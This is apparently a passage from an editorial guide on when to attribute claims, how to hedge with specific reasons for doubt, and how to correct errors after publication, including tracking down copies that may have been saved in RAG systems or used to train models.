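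"According to" is informative when knowing the source helps the reader judge the claim. "According to the operator, traffic fell by a fifth" shows that the figure comes from a company with an interest in it. The phrase also suits estimates, opinions and forecasts, and cases where the statement is itself the news, such as a minister announcing a policy.

Attributing a doubtful claim to a source does not make it fit to publish. "According to a newspaper, the tram opened in March 2019" may accurately report what the newspaper said, but an editor who has seen the official record knows that the date is wrong. "According to reports" is worse, because it hides who made the claim and how many independent sources there are. Attributing the tax dispute to a source does not remove the slant either, because readers will still connect the dispute with the delay.

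To decide whether attributing a claim is appropriate, an editor can imagine that the claim is false. If the attributed sentence would still tell readers something they need to know, such as what the operator told the council when asking for money, attribution is appropriate. Otherwise, the editor should confirm the claim or cut it.

A writer who attributes a claim often also needs to say what evidence there is for it, for example by adding "but has published no counts" after the operator's traffic figure. This is especially important for numbers, because some participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues found evidence more credible when it contained statistics, even though they did not know who had produced it.

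A hedge should give the reason for the doubt. "Traffic may have fallen" could mean that the counts are unreliable, that two studies disagree or that nobody has looked. A more specific version is "The city has counted traffic at only two junctions." A figure that changes over time needs the date of its data.

An editor who reports a disagreement between good sources should also explain what would settle it. The editor can usually leave out a mistake that further checking has resolved. But if many readers will already have seen a false claim, the editor should state that it is false and give the evidence, because those readers would otherwise go on believing it.

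A qualification belongs in the same sentence as the claim it limits. Other writers and models will quote, shorten and search the text in pieces, so a caveat two paragraphs away will often get lost.

### After publication

Checking should continue after publication, because sources change and readers find mistakes. The editor should keep the record of important claims (see the previous section) and add, for each claim, its location in the published text, the source's web address, a saved copy of the page and the date of the last check.

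Monitoring can focus on the most important claims and those likely to change. A program such as the one by Rao and colleagues can test the links every few months, and a citation manager or a retraction database can flag withdrawn papers. But the facts on a page can change while its link still works, so for the main claims, someone has to compare the current page with the saved copy.

A journal can retract a paper for reasons unrelated to the cited result, so the claim may still be true. The editor should read the retraction notice, stop citing the paper as support and look for independent evidence. If they find none, they should cut the claim and any conclusion that depends on it.

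After confirming an error, the editor should correct the sentence and everything derived from it, including the summary, charts, translations and downloadable files. A dated notice near the top should state what was wrong and what is right. Corrections also show which checks failed. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) used published correction notices to identify common types of factual error, and a publisher can do the same with its own. If half of its corrections concern dates, it should check dates separately before the next publication.

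By the time an error is found, other people may have used the text as a source. A company may have saved it in the collection that its RAG system searches, and a model may have been trained on it. The publisher cannot reach all of these copies, but it can search for distinctive phrases and figures from the faulty passage and write to the sites that repeated them, starting with the most widely read. It should also notify anyone who received the text directly, such as partners and newsletter subscribers.

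The corrected version should stay at the original address. If the publisher deletes the page, the copies remain and nothing contradicts them, which is what made bixonimania so convincing to chatbots. Full Fact's before-and-after questions suggest that an online correction can change the answers of chatbots with web search, though not reliably. If the notice contains both the error and the correction, ideally in one sentence, someone who searches for the error can find the correction more easily. An example is "An earlier version said that the Harwick tram opened in March 2019; it opened in May 2019."
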